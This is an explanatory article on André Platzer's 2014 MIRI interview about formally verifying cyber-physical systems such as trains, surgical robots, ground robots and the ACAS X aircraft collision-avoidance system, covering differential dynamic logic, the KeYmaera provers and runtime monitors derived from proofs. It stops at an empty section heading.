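# André Platzer's 2014 MIRI interview on verifying cyber-physical systems

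## The interview, the logic behind it and the train that prompted it

André Platzer is a computer scientist who works on proving that cyber-physical systems are safe. These are machines in which software controls a physical process, such as trains, cars, aircraft and surgical robots. He designed differential dynamic logic (dL) for reasoning about them. With students and colleagues, he built the software provers KeYmaera and KeYmaera X, which construct and check proofs in that logic.

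In February 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. Platzer was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and his work on trains and aircraft was far removed from the AI systems that concern MIRI. Muehlhauser's reason for interviewing him is clear from one question, in which he asked which methods would be most relevant to "achieving high safety assurances for the highly autonomous systems of the future". Two months later, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed another specialist in cyber-physical systems in *Paulo Tabuada on program synthesis for cyber-physical systems*.

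Platzer began with the mathematical models behind cyber-physical systems and argued that nobody can check the software and the physics separately. He explained dL, described a train model that had turned him toward practical problems, and credited the older mathematics he had drawn on. Muehlhauser then raised Levitt's 1999 argument that robots in open environments will need decision theory. Platzer answered that decision theory needs models too, and he used a surgical robot and an aircraft collision-avoidance system to show how careful designs still go wrong. This led to his main claim, that verification reduces a machine's correctness to the question of "whether we got the model right". The rest of the conversation was about how to answer that question, with obstacle-avoiding robots as the example.

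### A braking point picked from simulations

These models are hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change. In a computer-controlled train, for example, the computer reads its sensors and sets the brakes or motor at separate moments, and between them the train moves according to the laws of motion. Software that never crashes can still brake the train too late, and physics alone doesn't determine where the train will stop, because that also depends on the software's commands.

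Platzer had started working on dL at the beginning of his doctorate because he was curious what the logic of hybrid systems would look like. Then someone showed him a model of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a standard for keeping trains apart. He told Muehlhauser that whoever built the model had picked critical values, such as the point at which a train starts to brake, more or less at random, based on a few simulations. When the speed went up a little, the trains in the model collided.

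It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose a train travels at speed v toward a point it must not pass. It can brake at a rate b and accelerate at a rate up to A, and its controller takes up to ε seconds to react. In the worst case the train accelerates for the whole of those ε seconds before the brakes come on. It covers εv + Aε²/2 in that time and reaches the speed v + Aε. Stopping from there takes a further (v + Aε)²/(2b). Add the two distances, collect terms, and the braking point has to lie at least this far from the end:

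v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Platzer gave no figures for the model he saw, so this example assumes b = 0.5 m/s², A = 0.2 m/s² and ε = 1 s. At 50 m/s (180 km/h) the train needs about 2,570 m. An engineer who fixes the braking point at 2,600 m and simulates at that speed will see the train stop safely every time. At 55 m/s it needs about 3,102 m. If it starts braking at 2,600 m, even with no delay, it is still travelling at more than 20 m/s when it reaches the point it must not pass. The 2,600 m braking point is enough only up to about 50.3 m/s.

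More simulations would have caught this particular mistake, but they cannot show that no others remain. As Platzer (2012) explains in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, one bad run is good evidence that a system is unsafe, but positions and speeds vary continuously, so any finite set of tests leaves infinitely many situations untried. A proof has to cover them all at once, using variables in place of specific numbers, and this requires a formal language for describing the train.

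### Writing the train down

Programs in dL, which Platzer calls hybrid programs, have six basic parts:

- x := e sets the variable x to the value of e in an instant.
- ?Q tests whether the condition Q is true, and discards the run if it is false.
- α; β runs the program α and then β.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β, with nothing fixed in advance about which.
- α* repeats α any number of times, including none.
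- x′ = f(x) & Q lets x change continuously according to a differential equation, for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.

The choice, the repetition and the duration of the motion are nondeterministic, meaning they allow several possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. This suits physical systems, where nobody knows exactly when a radio message will arrive or what the driver ahead will do. It is also convenient because a designer can write "accelerate or brake" and leave out gears and passenger comfort.

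In this simplified train controller, z is the train's position, m is the end of the permitted track, and SB is the distance at which braking must start.

`train = ( ((?(m − z ≥ SB); a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {z′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*`

In each round, the controller either brakes or accelerates, and it may accelerate only if the end is at least SB away. A clock t then starts from zero, and the train moves for at most ε seconds without rolling backwards.

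Two kinds of formula turn a program into a claim. The box formula [α]P is true when P holds after every possible run of α. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true when P holds after at least one. Safety claims use the box, and claims that a machine can get somewhere use the diamond. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a page on Platzer's own site about his group's train proofs, gives this simple safety claim:

v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m

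If the train starts with enough room to stop, no run of the controller takes it past m. The operators [ ] and ⟨ ⟩ can also be nested, as in [α]⟨β⟩P, which means that after every run of α, some run of β makes P true.

### How the proof goes

Most of a dL proof consists of taking the program apart. A box around α ∪ β becomes two claims, one for each branch. A box around α; β becomes a box inside a box. A test becomes an "if", and an assignment becomes a substitution. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) states these rules as equivalences, so each step replaces a claim with simpler claims that together mean the same.

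Loops and motion are harder to handle this way. A loop may run any number of times, so unrolling it never ends. The proof instead needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that one round of the loop preserves, and that implies the result. For the train, the right invariant is the starting condition, v² ≤ 2b(m − z), which means that full braking from the current state would still stop the train in time. It implies z ≤ m, since v² cannot be negative. The proof must then show that one round preserves it, whether the train brakes or accelerates.

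The first case to check is braking. The invariant can be rewritten as v² + 2bz ≤ 2bm. While the train brakes, v changes at the rate −b and z at the rate v, so the left side changes at the rate 2v(−b) + 2bv, which is zero. Both sides therefore stay constant, and the inequality continues to hold. A condition that can be checked this way, from the rates of change alone and without calculating the train's position over time, is a differential invariant. The technique matters because most differential equations have no solution that anyone can usefully write down.

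Acceleration is harder because the left side now grows, and the proof needs a bound on how much. Let v₀ and z₀ be the speed and position when the round begins. After t seconds the speed is at most v₀ + At, which follows from comparing rates. The position should be at most z₀ + v₀t + At²/2, but comparing rates here requires knowing that v is at most v₀ + At. So one first proves the speed bound and adds it to the conditions that hold throughout the motion, a step called a differential cut, and then uses it to prove the position bound. Substituting t = ε into both bounds and requiring the invariant to still hold gives the braking distance from the section before last, now as a condition on SB that the proof requires.

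The end result is a statement of ordinary algebra about real numbers. A computer can in principle decide any such statement, though the time required can grow doubly exponentially.

Platzer proved that the rules of dL are complete relative to differential equations, meaning that every true dL formula follows by the rules from true facts about differential equations. Given all the facts about continuous motion, the rules are enough to prove everything else, including how program and physics interact. However, no source can supply all those facts, and the theorem does not guarantee that a computer will find the proof. Platzer points out that even for very simple classes of hybrid systems, no algorithm can settle every safety question. In practice the hard part is finding the invariant, and a designer who knows why the machine ought to be safe can often supply it.

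Platzer drew much of this machinery from earlier work in logic and mathematics. Vaughan Pratt introduced dynamic logic, with its box and diamond, in 1976 for ordinary programs, and Platzer added differential equations to it. He remarked to Muehlhauser that the original had always allowed a program several possible effects, which is slightly odd for software but exactly right for a physical machine. He took ways of reasoning about differential equations from Sophus Lie, the nineteenth-century founder of the theory of continuous groups. He compared differential cuts with the ordinary cuts in Gerhard Gentzen's work on proofs. An ordinary cut is the use of a lemma, and Gentzen showed that logic can in principle do without lemmas, but Platzer said that differential cuts turned out to be fundamental. Platzer built KeYmaera on KeY, a prover for Java programs, and its name is a pun on the Chimera,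 the hybrid monster of Greek myth.

### What the 2009 train study proved

MIRI's summary of the interview lists "verifying non-collision in the European Train Control System" among KeYmaera's real-world applications. This refers to a 2009 case study, *European Train Control System*, in which Platzer and Quesel verified a model of the system.

The most advanced level of ETCS does away with fixed sections of track. Instead, a trackside computer called the radio block controller sends each train a movement authority, which is a stretch of line it may use, and extends it as the train ahead moves on. If every train stays inside its authority and no two authorities overlap, trains cannot collide. So Platzer and Quesel could study one train and its controller without fixing the number of other trains.

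They wrote a skeleton of the protocol from the official specification and found it unsafe as it stood, because the specification did not state the limits that its free parameters must obey. They then worked those limits out. Their condition on the braking point is

SB ≥ (v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where d is the speed the train may still have at the end of its authority. Set d to zero, for a full stop, and it is the formula derived above. The repaired controller recalculates SB from the current speed in every round, which removes the fault in the model that Platzer had first seen. A second condition binds the radio block controller, which must not send a new authority that no train could physically obey.

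Platzer and Quesel also proved the braking condition sharp, meaning that any smaller value of SB allows a run in which the train loses the ability to stop in time. They also proved that a train can reach any position on the line if the track ahead keeps clearing. This second proof matters because a controller could be safe simply by never letting a train move.

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a related trap in models where safety depends on an assumption about the environment. A faulty controller can satisfy "if the assumption holds, the system is safe" by taking an action that makes the assumption false. According to the paper, the train study avoided this because Platzer and Quesel first worked out which states a train can still stop from, then built the controller around the answer. The paper adds that they used this process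 to design a correct controller, not to check an existing one.

Wind, friction and imperfect brakes make a real train's acceleration differ from what the computer commands. Platzer and Quesel modeled this by letting the actual acceleration differ from the commanded one by up to u in the dangerous direction. The braking condition has the same form, with b − u in place of b and A + u in place of A. In the example above, an error of 0.05 m/s² moves the braking point at 50 m/s from 2,570 m to about 2,856 m. KeYmaera proved the basic repaired model safe in about four minutes with no human help. The version with disturbances took six and a half minutes and five interventions.

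The proof covers a model of a train, so it assumes that b is the real train's braking power. Collision freedom also depends on correct reports of where each train's rear end is and on working gates. Later studies used more realistic models. Symbolaris lists a 2017 proof for trains with air-pressure brakes and a 2022 proof for the US Federal Railroad Administration's model of freight trains, which includes slopes, curves, resistance and the delay as brake pressure travels down the train. Work on ETCS as deployed has a different focus. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) checks trackside data against rules from the standard but does not cover the protocol or the motion of trains. A railway needs both kinds of checking, because a correct controller with the wrong distances in its database will brake in the wrong place.

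### Why anyone should believe the prover

A computer-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. If one rule in the prover contains a mistake, the prover may accept a false claim about a train. Such a mistake is hard to spot because users complain when a proof that used to work stops working, but "nobody notices if something suddenly would prove that should not" (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020, *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*).

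The original KeYmaera was exposed to this. KeY's machinery automatically applied each rule in more general settings than its programmer had written down. This is harmless for a choice between two branches, but it can invalidate a proof about a loop. For example, a proof might begin by assuming that the train is standing still and wrongly keep that assumption in the step about later rounds of the loop, when the train may be moving. The developers prevented such errors with special code, 788 lines of it for one operator alone, and all of it had to be correct.

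In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018), Platzer put the total at about 66,000 lines, all of them critical to the verdict. Mitsch and Platzer's retrospective gives roughly 136,000, and either total is too many lines to check by hand.

KeYmaera X, first released in 2015, shares no code with its predecessor. Its critical core is about 2,000 lines long. The core stores its axioms as plain formulas and instantiates them through a single mechanism, uniform substitution, which rejects unsound substitutions. Some 400 programs outside the core, called tactics, search for proofs. A faulty tactic can waste time or fail, but it cannot make the core accept a false theorem. KIT's *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems* lists a 2017 project in which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues proved the underlying calculus sound in two independent provers,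 Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

The figure of 2,000 lines somewhat understates how much code must be trusted, because KeYmaera X still hands the final algebra to outside programs. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list Z3, Mathematica and Wolfram Engine as trusted tools. A verified replacement is under development.

The prover remains in active use. Platzer has held a chair at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) since July 2022, according to *Platzer CV*. LS-Lab (2025), the account that publishes the software, released version 5.1.2 in July 2025, and the developers have since moved the code to Scala 3, a newer version of its programming language. In the 2026 round of a yearly comparison of such tools, Mitsch and colleagues report that KeYmaera X automatically proved 85 of 141 problems about continuous motion, up from 59 the year before. With hints from the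 user, it proved 56, down from 96, because a change to the command line had removed full automation as a fallback. The comparison also includes eight larger case studies, three of them from ETCS. KeYmaera X proved all eight with proof scripts written by people and five automatically.

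## Two robots: the faults that proofs found and the problem of the right model

Platzer told Muehlhauser that there are many ways to get a controller wrong even with perfect sensors. His example was a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. Its developers had followed best practice for safety-critical systems and scrutinized the controllers. They still had doubts, so they went to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which approached Platzer's group. Yanni Kouskoulas, who worked at the laboratory, used KeYmaera to find and fix two flaws.

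*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) describes the work. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a working space with flat planes that the tool must never cross. The tool moves freely until it comes within a distance D of a plane. The robot then resists more firmly as the tool gets closer, and stops it at the plane.

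An early version slowed the tool in every direction near a wall, even when the surgeon was pulling away. It kept the tool inside the walls in experiments, but the designers wanted something less clumsy. Their new rule, which was the one with the flaws, slows only the part of the motion directed at the wall. At distance d from the wall, in a zone of width D, the robot subtracts the fraction 1 − d/D of that part, which is half of it midway through the zone and all of it at the wall. If there are several walls, the robot applies the rule to each in turn, starting from the velocity the last correction left.

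### Two ways through the wall

The team's first model assumed that the robot responds instantly and continuously. KeYmaera proved the rule safe for a single wall under this assumption. The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on the real robot, whose computer sets the resistance in cycles of up to 18.2 milliseconds. The team discovered the problem when it tried to cover any number of walls. This requires a loop through the list of walls, and dL does not allow a loop to run at every instant of a continuous motion, which no computer could do either. The team therefore added the delay to the model and found that a fast enough tool can cross the whole zone of resistance between two cycles. Whether this happens in practice depends on the width of the zone and the tool's top speed. At 10 cm per second, the tool moves 1.8 mm in an 18.2-millisecond cycle.

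The geometric flaw appears where two walls meet at an acute angle. Suppose walls A and B meet at 60 degrees, and the surgeon slides the tool along B into the corner. The robot deals with A first and removes all motion into A. The remaining motion is partly into B, so the robot removes that part too. But at this angle, pushing the tool away from B also pushes it toward A. The tool ends up moving into A at a quarter of its original speed in that direction and slips out through the edge where the walls meet. Kouskoulas and colleagues found this kind of case when a proof attempt failed, and showed that it affects any algorithm that corrects for walls one after another in this way.

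Their replacement multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a single factor between 0 and 1. Each wall can only lower the factor, so no correction undoes another. The algorithm also calculates the tool's path over the next cycle. If that path would cross a wall, the algorithm picks a factor that makes the tool just touch the wall. The drawback is that a movement partly toward a nearby wall becomes slower in every direction.

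KeYmaeraD, a related prover for an extension of dL, checked that the new algorithm is safe for any number of planes, at any position and angle in three dimensions. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and checking it took 70 minutes on a laptop. The model simplifies the robot in some ways. For example, it scales the surgeon's force by a constant, while the real robot uses a nonlinear formula. The proof also doesn't cover the program that runs the algorithm.

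Platzer's account in the interview differs from the paper on two points. He called the timing flaw a bug "caused by the inertia of the system", but in the paper's model force sets the tool's speed directly, so the tool has no inertia and the flaw comes from the delay. He also said that only formal verification had found the bugs. According to the paper, the designers already knew of an irregularity at acute angles, though not what it would do in practice, and the timing flaw was evident "even without doing a formal proof". The failed proof settled the geometric question, but writing down a realistic model was enough to reveal the timing flaw.

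### How much room a moving obstacle needs

Platzer's other robot is a ground vehicle that drives among obstacles. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) gave the first proofs, and *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended them. Both papers start from the well-known dynamic window algorithm, in which the robot considers the arcs it could drive along, discards those on which it could not stop in time, and picks the most useful of the rest. The proofs show that the robot is safe whichever remaining arc it picks.

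It is less clear what "safe" should mean. No robot can prevent someone from running into it while it stands in a corner. The two works therefore prove several properties, which ask more of the robot as they go on and also require it to know more about the obstacles:

| Property | What the robot ensures | What it must know | Example distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Obstacles never move | 0.71 m |
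| Passive safety | No collision happens while it is moving | Obstacles' top speed | 1.91 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also stops far enough away for an obstacle to stop | Obstacles' top speed, braking power and reaction time | 2.91 m |

The distances follow from the train's braking formula, with s for the robot's speed. A robot that needs up to ε seconds to react may reach the speed s + Aε before it brakes, and then takes (s + Aε)/b seconds to stop. During all this time an obstacle with top speed V may be coming straight at it, and covers V(ε + (s + Aε)/b). Add this to the robot's own stopping distance, collect terms, and the robot must be farther from the obstacle than

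s²/(2b) + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

The 2016 article states the condition in this form, and the 2013 paper groups the same terms differently. If any obstacle is closer than this distance, the robot may only brake or, if already stopped, stay where it is.

The example assumes that the robot is moving at 1 m/s, can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², and reacts in 0.1 s. It needs 0.71 m of clearance if obstacles never move and 1.91 m if they can move at 1 m/s. Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's stopping distance, which is another metre if the obstacle brakes at 1 m/s² and takes half a second to react.

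Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions for imperfect sensors and brakes. An error in the robot's measured position adds directly to the distance. Weak brakes increase it much more. If a slippery floor can halve the robot's braking power, the distance grows from 1.91 m to about 3.6 m.

### Narrow doorways and corners that move

Switching from fixed to moving obstacles required only a small change to the model. But the proof then failed until the team limited the obstacles' speed, since no robot can avoid something that arrives arbitrarily fast. Apart from that limit, the obstacles could go anywhere.

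When postdocs in Platzer's group tried the verified controller on some examples, they came back frustrated because it avoided narrow doorways. The formula shows why. In the middle of a doorway one metre wide, the robot is half a metre from each side. With the values above and obstacles that can move at 1 m/s, it may do something other than brake only if it is travelling below about 0.22 m/s. In a gap narrower than 0.42 m, a robot that has stopped may not set off again. (The model treats the robot as a point, so the real gaps would be wider by the width of the robot.)

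The postdocs thought this was too cautious, since door frames don't move. Platzer was briefly puzzled too, then realized that the controller was right. Someone could come out from behind the frame at full speed, and until then the robot's sensors would show only the frame. A safe distance therefore has to be calculated as if a blind corner were an obstacle that can move at speed V. One metre from such a corner, the robot has to slow to about 0.54 m/s. If it treated the corner as fixed, it could pass at up to 1.22 m/s. Platzer noted that the verified robot slowed down when cutting corners and sped up when taking them wide, although nobody had programmed it to.

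About a month later, the group watched a dry run of a different controller, built without verification, and the robot sometimes hit things. The controller at first treated all obstacles as static and relied on fast sensing. With the numbers above, such a robot could be driving at 1 m/s only 0.71 m from a person who starts walking toward it at the same speed. Even if it braked at once, it would still be moving at about 0.6 m/s when they met. The group recommended accounting for moving obstacles, but the robot still collided after that change. The software now assumed that other agents could move but walls could not, so it did not allow for anything coming round a corner. The group asked and learned that partly hidden obstacles had been the troublesome cases in practice.

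This is Platzer's own account, and he did not say how many runs or collisions there were. The verified system vetoed the dangerous commands in simulation. He also said industrial partners confirmed that it worked in the conditions they cared about and was not overly cautious.

The story is good evidence that a proof can reveal consequences that experienced engineers miss. But the verified model handled corners correctly partly because it was too crude to distinguish walls from people. With a more detailed model that had fixed walls and a robot that could see everything, the proof could have been valid and the real robot could still have had the same collisions.

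### Checking the model

Platzer distinguished formal verification, "did I build the system right?", from formal validation, "did I build the right system?". Muehlhauser had brought up a similar distinction by the computer scientist John Rushby between logic doubt, which is about whether an argument is sound, and epistemic doubt, which is about whether our knowledge of the world is right. Platzer agreed with Rushby that logic doubt can become "a problem of the past", given strong enough provers. Epistemic doubt is harder to remove. The first proof about the surgical robot had no logical errors, but it was still no reason to trust the robot, because it assumed an instant response.

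The requirement can be wrong, as can the model. The 2016 article includes a property called passive orientation safety, for robots with a limited field of view. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, but if an obstacle it could not see runs into the robot, the obstacle is at fault. This is reasonable on a road with marked lanes, but in a corridor a robot could satisfy the property and still collide with someone who steps out from behind a door.

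One of the two remedies Platzer suggested in the interview is to keep meticulous track of every assumption, because the unstated ones tend to do the most damage. A dL claim helps because its formula includes the limits on braking power, reaction time and obstacle speed. Other assumptions, such as the robot being a point that only drives forward, are built into the model, and a reader has to know to look for them there.

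The other remedy is to test a model by proving ordinary facts about it, as chip designers also do. For example, one might try to prove that a braking robot never rolls backwards. This is true in the ground-robot model only because its designers required speed to stay at or above zero during the motion. Without that condition, the proof would fail and expose the omission. Such tests take little effort and catch slips, but they compare the model with what its designers expect. Engineers who all believe that corners stand still would not think to test for moving corners.

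### Monitors derived from proofs

To find out whether a model fits the world, one has to compare it with measurements. Platzer mentioned "promising progress" on validation in the interview without giving details. Later in 2014, Mitsch and Platzer published *ModelPlex*, a method that turns a verified model into a runtime monitor, which checks during operation that the machine's behaviour still fits the model. The method works as follows:

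1. Start from a proved safety claim, φ → [α*]ψ, where α is one round of control and motion.
2. Drop the loop. If every single round fits the model, the whole run does too, so it is enough to compare each measurement with the one before.
3. Replace the box with a diamond, and ask whether at least one run of α leads from the old measurement to the new one.
4. Apply the rules of dL until the program and its differential equations are gone. The formula has no proof, because it is false for some pairs of measurements. What remains is a set of arithmetic conditions on the old and new values, and these conditions are the monitor.

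Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a water tank of capacity m and current level x, whose controller may choose any inflow up to (m − x)/ε. The resulting check has two main conditions. The chosen flow must be within its limits, and the new level must equal the old level plus flow times elapsed time. If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and the controller acts every half second (ε = 0.5), the largest permitted inflow is 2 litres per second, so a command for 3 fails the check. If the controller chooses 1 instead, the command passes, and the level should be 9.5 litres half a second later. If the sensor then reads 9.8, the check fails because something other than the pump is filling the tank.

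The consequences depend on which check fails. A controller monitor examines each command before the machine carries it out. If the verified model does not allow a command, a fail-safe action such as braking replaces it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that this failure is recoverable because the bad command never reaches the motors. The controller can therefore be complicated and unverified.

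A model monitor checks whether the machine's motion after a command fits the physics in the model, so it can detect a mismatch only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks beforehand that a command will keep the machine safe for one more cycle even if the physics deviates from the model by some stated amount. If the model monitor often detects mismatches, the engineers should revise the model.

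The stated amount matters because no fallback can guarantee safety if reality can differ from the model without limit, and Mitsch and Platzer promise only a best effort in that case. Even if a monitor noticed the moment a supposedly fixed obstacle began to move, and the robot in the earlier example braked immediately, the robot would still hit the obstacle because it had left only 0.71 m. A monitor therefore reduces the problem of the right model but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to allow for moving obstacles in advance.

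Sensors are never exact, so the model behind a monitor has to include margins for error, or the monitor would trigger the fallback constantly. Monitors also vary in size, with 121 operations in the controller monitor for the 2013 ground robot and 19,850 in a model monitor for a car that obeys speed limits. Another difficulty is that the monitor's conditions are about real numbers, which computers round. VeriPhy, a later tool that Platzer describes in his overview, solves this problem by generating machine code with a proof that it respects the monitor. Even so, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that not every verified property can be monitored, and that a monitor depends on a correct translation of sensor data into the quantities it checks.

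### A test on real driving software

Ishii (2026) applied this approach to Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars, in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*. The study covers the component that steers the car and sets its speed to follow a planned path. A faithful model of this component contains trigonometric functions that make proofs difficult. Ishii therefore adapted a simpler ground-robot model by Bohrer, Platzer and others, in which the car heads for one target point at a time and can take any curve and acceleration within certain limits.

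Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that the modelled car stays within a set margin of the arc to its target and has the right speed if it arrives. He also proved that, as long as the car is moving and the target is ahead, some sequence of commands will get it there. He then modified Autoware to record its measurements and commands, and wrote a script that checks the recordings against the model's conditions. He calls this a manual version of ModelPlex. Because he wrote the script by hand, it lacks the guarantee of correctness that an automatically derived monitor has.

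Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo, using a lightweight simulator and a more realistic one with a physics engine. From the recordings he took several thousand overlapping stretches of driving, each ending at a target point. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, 84% of the stretches in the lightweight simulator and 77% in the realistic one met all the conditions and reached the target. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, the shares fell to 64% and 44%. The checks and the outcomes agreed best at tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s, which Ishii takes as the accuracy of the software.

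At every tolerance he tried, no stretch that passed the checks missed its target. This result goes beyond the proof, which shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will choose them. But it comes from testing and covers only the routes he simulated.

Seven tasks in the lightweight simulator and 19 in the realistic one produced no recordings because planning or control failed, and Ishii left them out of the analysis. He could not determine the exact cause of the failures in the realistic simulator. The experiments used no physical car. The script ran after the drives had finished, so it never intervened to stop a vehicle, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

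## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking a system built on decision theory

The proofs about trains and robots all depend on models that somebody wrote in advance. Muehlhauser presented Platzer with Levitt's (1999) argument that this approach will fail once robots leave controlled environments. Unpredictable things happen all the time on roads and in homes, and a robot cannot stop for each one because stopping may also be dangerous. At the time, most commercial robots relied on control theory, in which designers work out in advance how the machine should respond to its measurements. That requires a model of everything relevant that might happen, and nobody can write one for an open environment. Levitt concluded that robots will need decision theory. Designers would assign values to possible outcomes, and the robot would use these values to choose its actions.

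Platzer had some sympathy for the conclusion but rejected the argument, because decision theory needs models too. It needs initial probabilities, a model of how sensor readings change them, and a model of how undesirable each action is in each state. He said it is inconclusive to argue that "the cure to using models is to use ...".

This is a good objection to the argument as Levitt made it. The proofs about ground robots also show that a model can allow for events nobody listed, since the obstacles could move anywhere at up to a top speed. But a nondeterministic model gives little help when every available action could end badly. Choosing among those actions requires probabilities for the outcomes and a measure of how bad each one is. Platzer thought that some purposes call for probabilities, others for nondeterminism, and others for an adversary.

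Levitt also claimed that if a robot's perceptions were certain, almost no uncertainty about its behaviour would remain. Platzer called this a common fallacy. The surgical robot is evidence for his view, because both of its flaws would have occurred even with perfect sensors.

Other parts of Platzer's reply are less well supported. Levitt thought valuing outcomes would be computationally manageable because the number of values grows only in proportion to a few classes of things, such as roads, traffic signals, humans and animals. Platzer answered that even simple-looking planning problems are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. He added that a correct decision is no use to a robot if it comes half an hour late. But hardness in the worst case doesn't show that a particular robot's decisions are hard, and designers can do much of the calculation beforehand.

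Platzer also objected to Levitt's claim that perceptions relate to truth in a fundamentally different way from syntactic rules. He said this claim directly contradicts proofs by the logician Alonzo Church from 1936. Church's best-known result of that year is that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic is valid. That result is about formal statements, not sensors, and Platzer did not explain the connection.

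### A table of scores for pilots

Platzer's example of decision theory in practice was ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Both systems advise pilots on climbing and descending, but not on turning.

The rules in TCAS come from the geometry of flight paths. The designers of ACAS X instead used a Markov decision process, a model of choices with uncertain outcomes and penalties. The model includes the probabilities that an aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without advice. A near collision carries a large penalty and each alert a small one, because pilots who get too many alerts may start to ignore them. An optimisation program calculates the expected score of every piece of advice in each state of an encounter, taking into account what may happen afterwards, and the designers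 store these scores in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries in the table and picks the advice with the highest score, after adjustments for matters such as nearness to the ground. In an encounter with one other aircraft, it can give one of 16 pieces of advice, ranging from "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 ft/min or more", or none at all.

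This is close to what Levitt proposed, since people set the values and the hardest calculation is finished before take-off. But the advice is optimal only relative to the chosen probabilities and penalties. Making "no collisions ever" the highest value, which Platzer said might sound trivial, is difficult because people have to express it mathematically, decide how much an unnecessary manoeuvre should count, and choose models of the other aircraft and of the pilots. Skilled people had worked on ACAS X for years, yet Platzer had still seen an "optimal" interim version that nobody would want, though he did not describe it.

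In 2015 the developers expected ACAS X to be in operation around 2020, but in 2026 US rules still require TCAS on airliners. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to failures in airspace design and oversight. The airline pilots' union, ALPA, reports in *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) that the NTSB's 50 recommendations include moving new and existing aircraft from TCAS to ACAS X. Niles, in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*, reports the finding that a version called ACAS Xr would have given the airliner's crew about eight seconds to react, instead of about one.

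Congress has moved more cautiously. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*, the bill would set up a committee to develop recommendations for requiring ACAS Xa, the version for ordinary crewed aircraft. NTSB staff worried that the bill was too prescriptive and might harm the system's introduction. In her July *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) insisted that all 50 recommendations were necessary. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that House and Senate negotiators agreed on several safety reforms in November but had not settled military provisions.

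### Working out where advice is safe

The FAA asked Platzer's group and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins to analyse ACAS X. Nobody could prove that it prevents every collision, because no advice will help two aircraft that are flying head-on and are already too close. The table was also far too large to put into a prover. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore worked out a safe region for each piece of advice without using the table, then compared the regions with the table.

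A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The proofs assume that both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, that the other aircraft (the intruder) keeps a constant vertical speed, and that ACAS X has exact data on all positions and speeds. They also assume that the pilot obeys, which in the ACAS X specification normally means responding within five seconds with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravitational acceleration (g/4).

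Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, s the speed at which the aircraft approach each other, and h the intruder's height above the pilot's own aircraft. Advice to climb at a certain rate or faster allows many responses. The slowest is to accelerate upward at the minimum rate until the aircraft reaches the required climb, and then to hold it. Let L(t) be the height gained this way after t seconds, relative to the intruder's own vertical motion. Every permitted response keeps the aircraft at or above this path, so the advice is safe if, at every future time t,

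|r − st| > 500 or L(t) − h > 100

In other words, the aircraft are far enough apart horizontally, or the pilot is safely above the intruder.

In the dL model, ACAS X may issue any advice that meets its condition, the pilot may respond in any permitted way, and this can repeat any number of times. The team used KeYmaera to prove that no near collision can result. In a version with a reaction delay, the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction until the delay ends.

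Because the condition covers infinitely many moments, the team worked out the boundary of each safe region by hand, as a series of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that this description is equivalent to the condition. Checking a table entry then takes only simple arithmetic. The formulas use symbols instead of specific delays and accelerations, so they also apply to later versions of the table. They do not depend on the Markov decision process, so the check does not inherit mistakes from that process.

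### What the comparison found

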